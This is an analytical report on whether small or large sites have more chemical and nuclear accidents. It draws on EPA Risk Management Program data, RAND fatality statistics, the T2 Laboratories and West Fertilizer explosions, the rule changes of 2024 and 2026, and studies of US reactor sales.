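*The Role of Hazardousness and Regulatory Practice in the Accidental Release* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and Lowe, 2003) estimates the probability that a site would have at least one accident in five years. This rose from under 3% at sites with fewer than 10 full-time employees to nearly 30% at sites with 1,000, then levelled off. It seemed to fall again at sites with 5,000 or more, but there were too few of these to rule out chance. Worker injuries and property damage followed similar curves.

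To allow for the larger stocks at big plants, the researchers gave each site a score called the total hazard measure:

total hazard = Σ log₂(Qᵢ / Tᵢ)

Here Qᵢ is the largest quantity of chemical i that the site keeps, and Tᵢ is the EPA's reporting threshold for that chemical. The EPA set lower thresholds for more dangerous chemicals, so a pound of a very toxic gas counts for more than a pound of a less toxic one.

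Suppose a site holds 80,000 pounds of ammonia, which has a threshold of 10,000 pounds, and 10,000 pounds of chlorine, which has a threshold of 2,500. The ammonia is at eight times its threshold and adds 3 points to the score, because 2³ = 8. The chlorine is at four times its threshold and adds 2, for a total of 5. Doubling the ammonia would raise the score to 6, and so would adding a third chemical at twice its threshold. A chemical held at exactly its threshold adds nothing.

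| Total hazard measure | Chance of an accident in five years | Chance of a worker injury in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | Under 4% | 3–4% |
| 50–150 | About 40% | About 30% |
| 300–400 | Near 100% | 50–60% |

The average score was about 14, so the highest group contains very few sites and its figures are imprecise.

The measure is a better guide to how often accidents happen than to how bad they could be. A site with one chemical at 1,024 times its threshold scores 10, the same as a site with ten chemicals each at twice its threshold. The second site has more separate stocks that could leak, although the first could release far more in one accident. The EPA also required each site to estimate the effects of its worst possible release. These estimates tended to be higher at sites with higher scores, but security rules prevented the researchers from using them in their statistical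 work.

Sites under the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration's rules for hazardous processes had a much higher accident risk than other RMP facilities. These rules apply to the more dangerous processes, and size and stored hazard explained about half of the extra risk. The rest could reflect dangers that the hazard measure misses, so the comparison is not evidence that the rules failed.

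Kleindorfer and colleagues concluded that "it is not the small facilities per se" that are the main source of accidents. They attributed differences in accident rates to the way stored hazard combines with a site's size and location. Their data support this conclusion for accidents per site. But because the curves for employees and stored hazard are separate, they don't show whether a ten-person site is as safe as a 200-person site with the same chemicals.

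### Accidents per site, per worker and per pound

The comparison reverses if accidents are counted per employee instead of per site. In the table, the assumed chance of an accident is 3% at a five-person site and 30% at a 1,000-person site.

| | Five-person site | 1,000-person site |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident in five years | 3% | 30% |
| The same chance divided by employees | 0.6% | 0.03% |
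| Sites expected to have an accident, per 1,000 employees | 6 | 0.3 |

A five-person site has a tenth of the accident risk of a 1,000-person plant, but 20 times the risk per employee. If those 1,000 people worked at 200 five-person sites instead, about six of the sites would have an accident in five years.

The rate per site is the more relevant measure for people who live beside a site, because they are exposed to all of its accidents however many people work there. The rate per employee is closer to a worker's risk of injury. In the first round of filing, each accident injured about one worker on average. If that average were the same at sites of every size, someone at a five-person site would be 20 times as likely to be injured as someone at the large plant. Accidents at large plants may injure more people, though, which would narrow the difference. The EPA also told sites to leave contract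 workers out of their employee counts, so plants that use many contractors look more dangerous per employee than they are.

The number of accidents per employee doesn't measure how well a site handles its chemicals. A poultry plant may have 1,000 workers and use ammonia only for refrigeration, while a farm supplier's five workers may spend much of their day transferring it between tanks. The poultry plant would look safer by this measure even if it handled ammonia less carefully.

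A regulator deciding whether an industry should keep its chemicals at a few large sites or many small ones needs to know the accident rate per pound stored, which can be roughly estimated from the figures above. Between the lowest hazard group and the 50–150 group, the five-year chance of an accident rose by about 0.4 percentage points for each extra point of total hazard. Doubling a stock of one chemical adds one point, so it might raise a site's five-year risk from 4% to 4.4%, and the risk per pound would fall by 45%. Splitting a stock evenly between two sites would therefore nearly double the expected number of accidents, although each site would have only half as much to release.

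This estimate assumes that increasing the stock of one chemical adds as much risk as introducing another chemical with the same score. If most of the extra accidents came from having more chemicals and processes, a larger tank would add even less risk than estimated, and splitting the stock would look even worse.

### Small workplaces and small firms

The RMP employee figures are for individual sites, and a small site may belong to a very large company. A study of workplace deaths by the research organisation RAND (2006) separated site size from company size. It used more than 17,000 deaths that OSHA investigated across all industries from 1992 to 2001. It did not include deaths from highway crashes and assaults, which OSHA usually doesn't investigate.

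The table gives some of RAND's figures for manufacturing. They exclude logging, a very dangerous industry with many tiny firms.

| Deaths per 100,000 workers a year | Sites with 1–19 workers | Sites with 20–49 | Sites with 100–249 | Sites with 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with 1–19 workers | 3.3 | – | – | – |
| Firms with 20–49 | 21.7 | 2.3 | – | – |
| Firms with 100–249 | 22.6 | 4.7 | 2.4 | – |
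| Firms with 1,000 or more | 8.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Among firms of the same size, smaller sites had higher death rates. In the largest firms, the death rate at the smallest sites was about seven times that at the largest sites. But among small sites, those belonging to the smallest firms were the safest. At sites with fewer than 20 workers, the death rate was more than six times as high when the site belonged to a firm with 20–49 workers as when the site was the entire firm.

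RAND had expected small firms to be the most dangerous because they save less on insurance when they prevent injuries, face lower fines and have fewer safety specialists. Its only explanation for finding otherwise was that a small firm's owner often works on site and may feel more responsible for the workers than a hired manager would. RAND had no earlier evidence for this explanation.

The kind of work could also explain the pattern. A mid-sized manufacturer's small sites may be repair yards or depots, where the work is more dangerous than in its main plant. RAND accepts that firms may place riskier work at small sites, which would exaggerate the effect of small size. When RAND compared sites within narrower industries, the smallest sites usually still had the highest death rates, but the differences were smaller.

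RAND also separately analyzed manufacturing plants from 1984 to 1995, adjusting for union membership and whether a plant was in a metropolitan area. Among plants of the same size, those owned by the smallest firms again had lower death rates than those owned by the largest. The good record of single-site small firms is therefore probably not peculiar to one dataset.

Injury statistics give the opposite result for small workplaces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational injuries and illnesses and establishment size* (2007) reports that workplaces with up to 10 people had the lowest rate of any size in 2006, at 1.9 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers. Workplaces with 50 to 249 people had the highest rate, at 5.5. Small firms may report fewer of their injuries, which is the main reason RAND used deaths instead.

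### Everyday injuries and major accidents

RAND's results apply to chemical disasters only if the firms that protect their workers from falls and machinery also prevent explosions and toxic releases. Many safety managers believe they do, because good management should reduce both. Others argue that firms focus on what they measure. A company that tracks minor injuries may neglect rare dangers, as BP did before the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion.

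Elliott and colleagues tested this in their 2007 study by matching 1,086 RMP facilities with their 1996–2000 records of everyday injuries and illnesses. They compared these records with RMP accidents that injured someone, and with those that caused a death, an evacuation, an order to shelter indoors, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage.

The 53 sites that had a major accident had fewer everyday injuries and illnesses than the other sites, at 2.6 per 100 workers a year compared with 3.5. The difference was due to the types of business involved. Poultry plants and other food processors had many everyday injuries but fairly small stocks of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants had few everyday injuries but much larger stocks.

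After adjusting for total hazard, the researchers found no statistically significant link between everyday injury rates and either kind of accident. Sites with more than 10 everyday injuries per 100 workers seemed more likely to have an RMP accident that injured someone, but chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 14% of the time. Only 95 sites had accidents with injuries and 53 had other serious accidents, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. The results do show that a low everyday injury rate is poor evidence that a plant is safe from a major accident.

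The study also includes few small sites. OSHA's injury survey mostly covers workplaces with at least 40 employees, and the matched sites averaged about 400. The study therefore gives little reason to think that the owner-run firms in RAND's study would be unusually good at preventing chemical releases.

### Parent companies

A parent company may affect a site's safety through money, expertise or pressure from head office. In *Drivers of accident preparedness and safety* (2004), Kleindorfer, Elliott and colleagues linked RMP accidents to the finances of the sites' parent companies. According to their 2007 review, they had full financial data for 306 parent companies, which owned 2,023 of the sites, and adjusted for each company's average site size and total hazard.

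Larger companies had fewer accidents at comparable sites. Each additional $1 billion in a parent company's annual sales was associated with 1.9% fewer accidents the following year (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 3.4%) and 2.6% fewer injuries. The difference between companies of similar size is small, but it would compound to about 17% fewer accidents for a company with $10 billion more in sales.

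Each doubling of a company's ratio of long-term debt to shareholders' equity was associated with a 12.2% higher risk of injury (confidence interval 3.5% to 21.7%). At eight times the debt ratio, the risk would be about 41% higher. Kleindorfer and colleagues suggest that creditors bear much of the cost of an accident at a heavily indebted company but have no say in its safety spending. This explanation resembles Shavell's argument about judgment-proof firms.

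The results for profit were less consistent. Each additional percentage point of return on equity was associated with 0.8% fewer accidents, but return on assets had no clear link with accidents or injuries. Since the researchers tried several financial measures, one or two could have shown a link by chance.

Large sites therefore had more accidents, but among sites of similar size and hazard, those owned by large parent companies had fewer. Kleindorfer and colleagues explain the second result by saying that a company with high sales loses more when an accident stops production. A large company can also spread the cost of a team of safety engineers over many plants. The financial data can't distinguish between these explanations. The hazard measure also doesn't make all sites comparable, because a food company's refrigeration plant and a chemical maker's reactor could have the same score but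 need very different precautions.

Differences in reporting could also explain part of the result. The researchers could think of no plausible reason why companies with higher sales would under-report accidents. But many sites reported accidents that had no consequences, and large companies with specialist legal staff may have been less likely to file reports that the rules didn't require.

The study covered only 13% of the sites that had filed. It left out every firm without public accounts, including family businesses, farm cooperatives, town waterworks and nearly all small firms, so its results compare large companies with even larger ones. They are compatible with RAND's finding that small sites had lower death rates in firms with 1,000 or more workers than in most mid-sized firms. If chemical accidents followed RAND's pattern for firms of every size, the smallest owner-run firms would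 also do well, but the parent-company data cannot be used to test this.

### Accident rates since 2000

Accidents at RMP facilities have become less frequent. The table counts only accidents with reportable consequences and divides them by facility-years.

| Period | RMP facilities | Accidents per year | Accidents per 100 facility-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years before the 1999–2000 filing | 15,145 | 291 | 1.9 |
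| Five years before the 2004–05 filing | 12,065 | 186 | 1.5 |
| 2004–13 | 12,542 | 152 | 1.2 |
| Recent years | 11,740 | About 100 | 0.9 |

The last row comes from EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2023). The rates are approximate because each uses the number of sites at a single point in time, and some sites left the system by reducing their stocks.

Kleindorfer and colleagues found that the accident rate also fell among the 10,446 sites that filed in both of the first two rounds, so changes in which sites filed don't explain the whole decline. Nearly all the improvement was in accidents that injured workers or contractors. The number of accidents with off-site consequences did not fall, and the sites' total hazard scores rose over the same period. Either the sites had become better at handling larger stocks, or they had become less inclined to report minor injuries.

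Accidents remained concentrated at a few sites and in the more hazardous industries. In the EPA's records for 2004–13, 1.8% of sites had 48% of the accidents. Chemical manufacturing sites made up 12% of the total but had 35% of the accidents. They had about 36 accidents per 100 sites over the ten years, compared with 9 per 100 in all other sectors combined.

The EPA used industry and accident history, not the number of employees, to decide which sites faced the strictest requirements in a rule it adopted in 2024. Refineries and chemical manufacturers with the more demanding class of processes had to study safer technologies. Those that had a recent accident, were near another such plant or used hydrofluoric acid in a particular refining process also had to adopt some safer measures. The EPA expected these requirements to account for more than 80% of the rule's cost.

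In February 2026 the agency's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* proposed cutting back many of the 2024 requirements. According to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements*, the agency argued that the earlier rules were already working, citing a fall in reportable accidents from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The Environmental Protection Network, which opposes the cuts, replied in *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) that 335 accidents in those ten years had effects off site. It also pointed out that the decline came before the main parts of the 2024 rule took effect. The figures therefore can't show whether the new requirements would have prevented more accidents.

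## Small chemical sites and gaps in regulation

The EPA's accident rates describe only the sites and chemicals that its rules cover. If a small site holds too little of a listed chemical, or uses a dangerous chemical that isn't on the list, it may fall outside the rules, and its accidents are then missing from the records.

### Who has to comply

Two federal programmes aim to prevent major chemical accidents. The EPA's RMP rule mainly protects people who live nearby, and OSHA's process safety management standard protects workers. Both apply when a process holds more than a set quantity of a listed chemical. OSHA's standard also covers processes with at least 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid or gas.

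The threshold applies to each process, not to the whole site. A site with 9,000 pounds of ammonia in each of two separate systems is outside the RMP rule, while a site with 11,000 pounds in one system has to file a risk management plan.

The RMP rule sorts processes into three levels.

| Level | Processes covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | No recent accident with off-site effects, and no homes, schools or other public places within reach of the worst possible release | Minimal |
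| Program 2 | Everything not in Programs 1 or 3 | A hazard review and a simplified prevention programme |
| Program 3 | Not eligible for Program 1, and either under OSHA's standard or in certain industries | A full hazard analysis, a formal review of any change to the process and checks before start-up |

The EPA designed Program 2 largely for simpler processes at smaller businesses.

Other exemptions depend on the type of business. OSHA's standard exempts retailers, and for years OSHA treated any site as a retailer if it earned more than half its income from selling hazardous chemicals directly to their users. A depot that sold ammonia to farmers in bulk therefore qualified, according to *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. The board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue rules or fines. OSHA narrowed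 the exemption in 2015, a change that would have brought more than 3,800 sites under the standard by the fertiliser industry's count. A federal appeals court overturned the change the next year because OSHA had not followed the formal rulemaking process.

Through a condition in OSHA's yearly budget, Congress also bars the agency from routine safety inspections of employers with ten or fewer workers in industries with low injury rates. This may exempt sites at high risk of a major chemical accident, because Elliott and colleagues found that everyday injury rates poorly predict that risk.

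Sites outside the RMP rule still have a general legal duty to prevent dangerous releases. But they don't have to file a plan, so the EPA may not know about them until they have an accident.

### From 66,000 expected filers to 12,000

The EPA expected more than 66,000 sites to file under the RMP rule, but only 15,145 did so in 1999–2000. One reason is that in 1999 Congress exempted flammable fuels that a site burns itself or sells at retail, which removed many propane users and dealers from the rule even though their propane was as dangerous as before. Other sites avoided filing by cutting their stocks.

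In the second round (2004–05), the number of filers fell to 12,065. Only 10,446 sites filed in both rounds and stayed registered, so almost a third of the original sites had left and about 1,600 others had joined.

Kleindorfer and colleagues attribute much of the decline to owners who reduced their stocks or diluted their chemicals until the rule no longer applied. Other owners switched to safer materials, such as alternatives to chlorine gas for water treatment. A waterworks that gives up chlorine gas removes the danger of a toxic cloud, but a farm supplier that cuts its ammonia from 10,500 pounds to 9,500 drops out of the EPA's records while keeping about 90% of the hazard.

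Some sites may also have stopped filing without making any change. Kleindorfer and colleagues found gaps in registration despite the EPA's enforcement, and sites differed in how they calculated the quantities they held. Among sites that filed twice, total hazard scores rose and the areas that their worst releases could affect hardly changed, so there is little sign of a general fall in hazard. The drop in filers therefore probably overstates the drop in hazard. The records cannot show by how much, because sites that leave the programme stop reporting their stocks.

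### T2 Laboratories

A chemist and a chemical engineer founded T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, in 1996 to blend solvents. In 2004 the firm began making a gasoline additive called MCMT. The first step combined molten sodium with an organic liquid and gave off heat, which a water-cooled jacket around the reactor had to remove. On 19 December 2007, during the 175th batch, the cooling failed and the reactor exploded with the force of 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four people, including one of the owners, and injured 32, most of whom worked at neighbouring businesses.

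The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded in *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) that the accident happened mainly because T2 did not recognise that the reaction could run out of control. Both owners had worked in the chemical industry, but neither had experience with reactive processes. They took the chemistry mainly from old patents, which explain how to make a substance but generally not what can go wrong. The chemist tested the reaction in a one-litre glass vessel and never heated it above 380°F. In the board's tests, a second and far more violent reaction began above 390°F.

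The small laboratory vessel also gave a misleading idea of how much cooling the process needed, because it never needed any. T2's production reactor held 2,450 gallons, or about 9,300 litres. A vessel of the same shape with 9,300 times the volume has only about 440 times the surface, so each litre has about one twenty-first as much surface through which to lose heat, and the production reactor could not run safely without cooling.

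Three of the first ten batches produced unexpected heat, and the reaction ran out of control in two of them, the first and the fifth. T2 changed the recipe each time instead of stopping to find the cause. After the eleventh batch, it told its investors that full production had begun. In 2005 it increased the batch size by a third, and there is no record of a new safety analysis. The cooling system had no backup, and the firm repaired its parts only when they failed.

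Neither federal programme covered the process. T2 used no listed chemicals, and OSHA's tests showed that the mixture did not meet its definition of a flammable liquid. If OSHA's standard had applied, T2 would have needed a formal hazard analysis and a review of the larger batches. The board thinks a thorough hazard study would probably have revealed the need for more testing and the limits of the cooling and pressure relief systems. One of T2's design consultants had pointed out the need for such a study, but the board found no evidence that T2 ever did one. A legal requirement might have led T2 to do one, but the company did not fully comply even with the rules that did apply to it. It left MCMT off a chemical inventory it had to file, probably because of a consultant's oversight.

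More inspections would probably have helped less, because an inspector checking the stored chemicals would have been unlikely to discover a reaction that the owners didn't know about. The city's fire department had inspected T2 and practised for a sodium fire.

The lack of expertise extended beyond small firms. In a 2006 survey of 180 US chemical engineering departments, only 11% required students to learn about process safety. Morton International, a large manufacturer, had an explosion in 1998 partly because it too had failed to recognise a reactive hazard.

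### West Fertilizer

West Fertilizer sold farm supplies in West, Texas, a town of about 2,800 people. On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out in its wooden fertiliser building, which held 40 to 60 tons of ammonium nitrate in plywood bins. About 30 tons exploded, killing 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injuring more than 260 people. Federal investigators concluded in 2016 that someone had started the fire deliberately, but safer storage might have kept it from causing an explosion.

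The most important gap was that neither the RMP rule nor OSHA's process safety standard covered the site's ammonium nitrate. The RMP rule applied to the site's ammonia, under Program 2, while the OSHA standard did not list ammonium nitrate and exempted the site as a retailer. OSHA's separate explosives standard had provisions on ammonium nitrate but required sprinklers only for bagged stocks of more than 2,500 tons, according to DTN's *OSHA Shortfalls Seen in West, Texas* (2016). The board thought sprinklers would probably have made the disaster less severe.

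Regulatory coverage may also have affected which dangers people noticed. According to Texas Farm Bureau's *Federal report released on West Fertilizer explosion*, the board found that employees and emergency responders were more aware of the hazards of the ammonia than of those of the ammonium nitrate. Ammonia's smell and the injuries it causes in ordinary use could also explain the difference.

Inspections were rare. OSHA had last visited in 1985, when it cited the firm for violations involving ammonia and respiratory protection. A visit in 2012 might have found the exposed wiring or poor storage, but an inspector would have had few clear rules on ammonium nitrate to enforce. An insurer surveyed the site and dropped the firm in 2010 for not dealing with the problems found, but at least some of the surveys did not consider the ammonium nitrate.

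West's next policy covered only $1 million, while insurance losses totaled about $230 million, according to Safety News Alert's *Multiple failures, including by regulators, led to explosion that claimed 15 lives*. The firm filed for bankruptcy and was judgment-proof in Shavell's sense.

Lack of expertise mattered too. T2 would have had to discover an unknown reaction, but earlier fires and explosions had already shown that ammonium nitrate was dangerous. West needed someone to tell it about this hazard, or to require bins that would not burn.

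The Agricultural Retailers Association opposed wider coverage, arguing that OSHA's process safety standard was designed for manufacturers, that West's ammonia tanks had withstood the blast, and that applying the standard to fertiliser retailers would cost more than $100 million. Spread over 3,800 sites, that is about $26,000 each. Feedstuffs' *West Fertilizer explosion scrutinized* reports that the association also objected to adding ammonium nitrate to the RMP rule, because the rule mainly covers releases into the air and the fertiliser is a solid.

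The explosion hazard should still be regulated, but under a different rule. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had told OSHA that it could clarify its explosives standard instead of extending the process safety standard. The board also asked the EPA to add ammonium nitrate to the Risk Management Program (RMP) rule. The EPA did not do so when it amended the rule in 2017, and the board classed the response as unacceptable (*Status Change Summary*).

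### Accidents missing from the records

T2 and West do not show how often small sites have serious accidents, because the board investigates sites after something has gone badly wrong and does not study the many small firms that have had no such accident. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many small sites used similar processes and for how long, and a comparison with large sites would require the same information about them. Even then, a rate based on one explosion would be very imprecise. If a group of sites has one explosion in some period, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number in that period runs from 0.03 to 5.6.

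The two cases expose a weakness in the accident records. T2 was not an RMP facility. West was, but the EPA counts only releases of listed chemicals, so neither explosion belonged in its accident totals. Together the explosions killed 19 people, compared with 32 killed in all the accidents that 15,145 sites reported in the first round of filing, which covered five years.

The board had already identified 167 serious accidents involving reactive chemicals in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001, with 108 deaths. More than half involved chemicals that neither federal programme covered. Many happened at small manufacturing sites, but large sites also run reactive processes. The low accident rate that Elliott and colleagues found at small RMP facilities therefore covers only listed chemicals. Adding the missing accidents would raise the rates for both small and large sites, but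 the available figures don't show which would rise more.

### Whether stricter rules reduce accidents

Regulated sites often have worse accident records than unregulated ones because regulators put the strictest rules on the most dangerous processes. Suppose that without rules, complex plants would have 20 accidents per 100 sites and simple plants would have four. If a rule applied only to complex plants and halved their accident rate, they would still have two and a half times as many accidents per site as simple plants. A raw comparison of the two groups would therefore make the rule look harmful even though it prevented half the accidents at complex plants.

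Comparing states has similar problems. In 2019 the EPA found that accident rates were no lower in states and localities that already required plants to study safer technologies, and it dropped a national requirement for such studies. It later decided that the evidence was too limited, because New Jersey, one of those states, had at most two accidents a year in the relevant industries. If New Jersey would average ten accidents a decade without its rule, chance alone would produce five or fewer in about 7% of decades. A rule that halved the risk could therefore be hard to distinguish from one that had no effect.

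Comparing the same sites over time is also inconclusive. Kleindorfer and colleagues suggest the RMP rule may have helped reduce accidents among sites that filed twice, but they had no comparable group of sites not covered by the rule.

The evidence on inspections is better, though it doesn't cover chemical disasters. In a 2012 study in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared California workplaces that the state had randomly chosen to inspect with similar workplaces it had not chosen. Injuries fell by about 9% more at the inspected workplaces. Random selection avoids the problem that inspectors usually go to the most dangerous sites. But inspectors can see an unguarded machine more easily than a flaw in a chemical process, so the effect on major accidents could be much smaller.

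National trends are also inconclusive. Reportable accidents at RMP facilities fell by 45% between 2014 and 2023, while the number of registered sites fell by only 7%, so the drop in sites does not explain the decline. SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) summarises a newer analysis, which found that accidents involving releases of dangerous chemicals rose by 57% between 2021 and 2025. The two counts may not include the same events, and comparisons between two single years depend heavily on the years chosen.

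### The 2024 rule and its proposed rollback

The EPA has changed direction repeatedly since the explosion in West, Texas. Its 2017 amendments tightened the RMP rule, but most of the key provisions never took effect, and in 2019 the agency rescinded or weakened some of them. In 2024 it restored many. Besides the requirements on safer technologies, the 2024 rule required sites in Programs 2 and 3, after any reportable accident, to investigate the underlying causes and have an outside auditor do their next compliance audit. Program 3 sites also had to let qualified operators shut down a process that might cause a catastrophic release. The EPA estimated that the rule would cost about $257 million a year.

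The 2024 rule had no general exemption for small businesses, but its most expensive duties applied only to refineries and chemical manufacturers. The EPA later estimated that cutting the rule back would save 2,257 small private firms an average of $87,400 each over ten years, and 590 small public bodies an average of $2,150. Savings probably vary widely among the private firms, because a small chemical manufacturer would have to study safer technologies under the 2024 rule and a farm supplier would not.

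In March 2025 the EPA said it was reconsidering the rule, and in February 2026 it proposed removing most of the new requirements. Existing plants would no longer have to study or adopt safer technologies, although new Program 3 processes would need an initial study. The EPA expects the changes to save $235–240 million a year, more than 90% of its estimate of the 2024 rule's cost.

The proposal would also either drop the outside audits or require them only after two accidents in five years. In the first round of filing, 1,173 sites reported at least one accident and 338 reported more than one, so requiring two would exclude about 70% of the sites with accidents. It would exclude almost every small site, because a site with a 3% chance of at least one accident in five years, roughly the figure for the smallest RMP facilities, has only about a one in 2,000 chance of two or more. A badly run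 small site would usually not be audited under either version, because most such sites have no accident in any given five years.

The proposal's 14 topics do not include the list of chemicals, so ammonium nitrate and processes like T2's would stay outside the RMP rule. The proposal was not yet final in August 2026, when Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) described it, and the Office of Management and Budget lists it at the proposed-rule stage. Sites must comply with most of the 2024 requirements by 10 May 2027 unless the EPA changes the rule or the deadline first.

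## Nuclear operators with one plant or many

Every commercial reactor in the United States needs an NRC licence, so no small nuclear operator can fall outside the rules and the records as T2 Laboratories did. For decades most utilities with reactors had only one or two, while a few had six or more. Several studies of these companies provide evidence on whether an operator with many reactors runs each one more safely than an operator with one.

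### Too few accidents to compare

Serious reactor accidents are so rare that an operator's record of them is almost no guide to its risk. If each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year, a fleet of 103 reactors has about a 10% chance of at least one such accident in ten years, and an operator with one reactor has a 0.1% chance. If that operator were three times as dangerous, its chance would still be only 0.3%. Worldwide data add little, since *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* uses a dataset of only 216 events, including many lesser incidents.

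Researchers instead count scrams, which are initiating events and far more common than core damage. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) studied 47 US reactors from 1976 to 1991. Its figures imply about 3,600 unplanned outages, about 2,600 of which began with a scram. That is between three and four scrams per reactor each year, tens of thousands of times the assumed rate of core damage.

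A scram protects the reactor but carries some risk. The sudden shutdown puts heavy mechanical and thermal loads on equipment and may cause something else to fail. Each scram is also another chance for a safety system to fail. David and colleagues add that if scrams become routine, operators may stop following emergency procedures.

The other common measures have weaknesses of their own.

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
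|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Unplanned emergency shutdowns | Most are far from becoming serious accidents |
| Fires | Fires at the plant | Few per reactor |
| Escalated enforcement | NRC action over more serious violations | Depends on what inspectors find and how they respond |
| Worker exposure | Radiation doses received by staff | Depends partly on how much repair work a plant needs |

Event counts depend heavily on how significant an event must be to be included. French operators report about 12,000 events a year, but only 600–800 count as significant for nuclear safety. Enforcement may also be uneven. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) concluded that the internal dynamics of regulatory agencies can make nuclear oversight less consistent.

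None of these measures covers every kind of danger. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl began with events inside the plant that human error made worse. An operator's scram rate might give some warning of such an accident, but not of one like Fukushima, which began with an earthquake and a tsunami.

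### The sale of 48 reactors

Sales of American power reactors let researchers compare operators before and after a change of ownership. Until the late 1990s, utilities owned all of them. State regulators generally let utilities charge enough to cover their costs and earn a return on their investments, so a utility could usually pass on the cost of replacement power when a reactor stood idle. Several states then opened their electricity markets to competition and encouraged utilities to sell their power plants. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the 103 reactors to independent power producers.

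The buyers were often companies that already had reactors. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, report that the three largest companies ended up with a third of US nuclear capacity. According to a 2011 version of their study, whose figures may differ slightly from the published ones, the average reactor belonged to a company that ran fewer than three others in the mid-1990s and more than six others by 2009.

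Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Davis and Wolfram found a sign of cost-cutting in limited staffing data. Average employment fell by 18% at six plants that changed hands and by about 6.5% at 24 that did not.

But an independent producer also loses a lot of money when a reactor stops. At a price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor brings in about $10 million a week, little of which goes to fuel. A pump failure that shuts the reactor for a week could cost more than years of careful pump maintenance. The owner therefore has a financial reason to prevent malfunctions, even those that would never harm the public.

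### Safety after the sales

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested which of these effects was stronger. She could not simply compare each reactor before and after its sale, because safety was changing across the whole industry. Instead, she used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at unsold reactors from the change at sold ones:

effect of sale = (after − before at sold reactors) − (after − before at unsold reactors)

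Suppose sold reactors went from 1.2 scrams a year to 0.6, while unsold reactors went from 1.0 to 0.7. Scrams fell by 0.6 in the first group and 0.3 in the second, so the estimated effect of the sales is a fall of 0.3. Permanent differences between the groups, such as reactor design, do not affect this estimate. It does depend on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sales.

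In a later summary of her results, Hausman reports that initiating events, fires, escalated enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell at sold reactors relative to the others. The estimates are noisy because unsafe events are rare, but their direction was the same in several versions of her model. The sold reactors also generated more electricity, which might have been expected to give them more chances for something to go wrong.

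The four measures are related, so their results are not independent evidence. Workers receive much of their radiation dose during refuelling and repairs, so a plant that finishes this work sooner may have lower doses even if its staff are no more careful. A single malfunction can also cause a scram and lead to an enforcement action.

Davis and Wolfram's estimate of the effect on scrams is uncertain. They counted 831 automatic scrams in 1999–2009, or 0.73 per reactor-year. At that rate, a single reactor would expect about seven scrams in ten years, and chance alone would usually produce between three and 13. Sales were associated with about 30% fewer scrams. The statistical test implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 65% fewer to 5% more, so a large increase is unlikely but no change is possible. In their plot of the raw rates, scrams fell steadily in both groups, with little sign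 that the groups diverged.

The sold reactors had also performed unusually badly shortly before the sales. Between 1996 and 1998, ten US reactors had outages of at least a year, and utilities later sold seven of them. NRC inspectors had found dozens of problems at several plants in those years. Owners may have fixed these problems during the long outages, so safety could have improved without a sale. Davis and Wolfram found that the gain in electricity output was somewhat smaller but still clear when they excluded these outages. The repairs are therefore less likely to explain the gain in output, but they could still explain any improvement in safety.

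Sold and unsold reactors are easier to compare because states, not individual plant owners, made most of the decisions about selling. In every state but Michigan, utilities sold either all of their reactors or none, so buyers had little chance to choose reactors that were about to improve. However, the two groups were in different parts of the country. Most of the sold reactors were in the Northeast and Midwest, while two-thirds of the unsold ones were in the South.

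Hausman thinks the sales worked partly because the NRC could shut down an unsafe plant, which made poor safety expensive, and she does not conclude that competition can replace safety regulation. Limited liability still leaves owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, as in Shavell's model of firms worth less than the harm they could cause. An owner about to close a plant for good may also skip repairs because it has few future profits to protect.

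### The years 2008 and 2009

Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai re-examined the evidence on initiating events in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019). After correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods, they found a much smaller and less statistically significant effect. When they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer significant in any version of their analysis.

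Omitting data makes an estimate less precise, so the loss of significance alone does not prove that the sales had no effect. But utilities had sold 36 of the 48 reactors by the end of 2002, so if the new owners had quickly made their plants safer, the data from before 2008 should show at least part of the improvement. A slow improvement in maintenance could explain a later difference, but so could an unrelated event that affected the two groups differently in those two years.

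Hausman (2019) responded in *Comment* to the issues Lei and Tsai had raised. Their criticism concerns initiating events and does not directly address her results for fires, enforcement or radiation exposure. But initiating events are one of the main measures of reactor safety, and a result that depends so much on two years is weak evidence that the sales improved safety. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that safety did not get noticeably worse.

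### The effect of a larger fleet

A typical sold reactor got a new owner, lost its regulated prices and joined a larger fleet at about the same time. Hausman's estimates combine the effects of these changes, so even a clear improvement after the sales would not show that large nuclear operators are safer.

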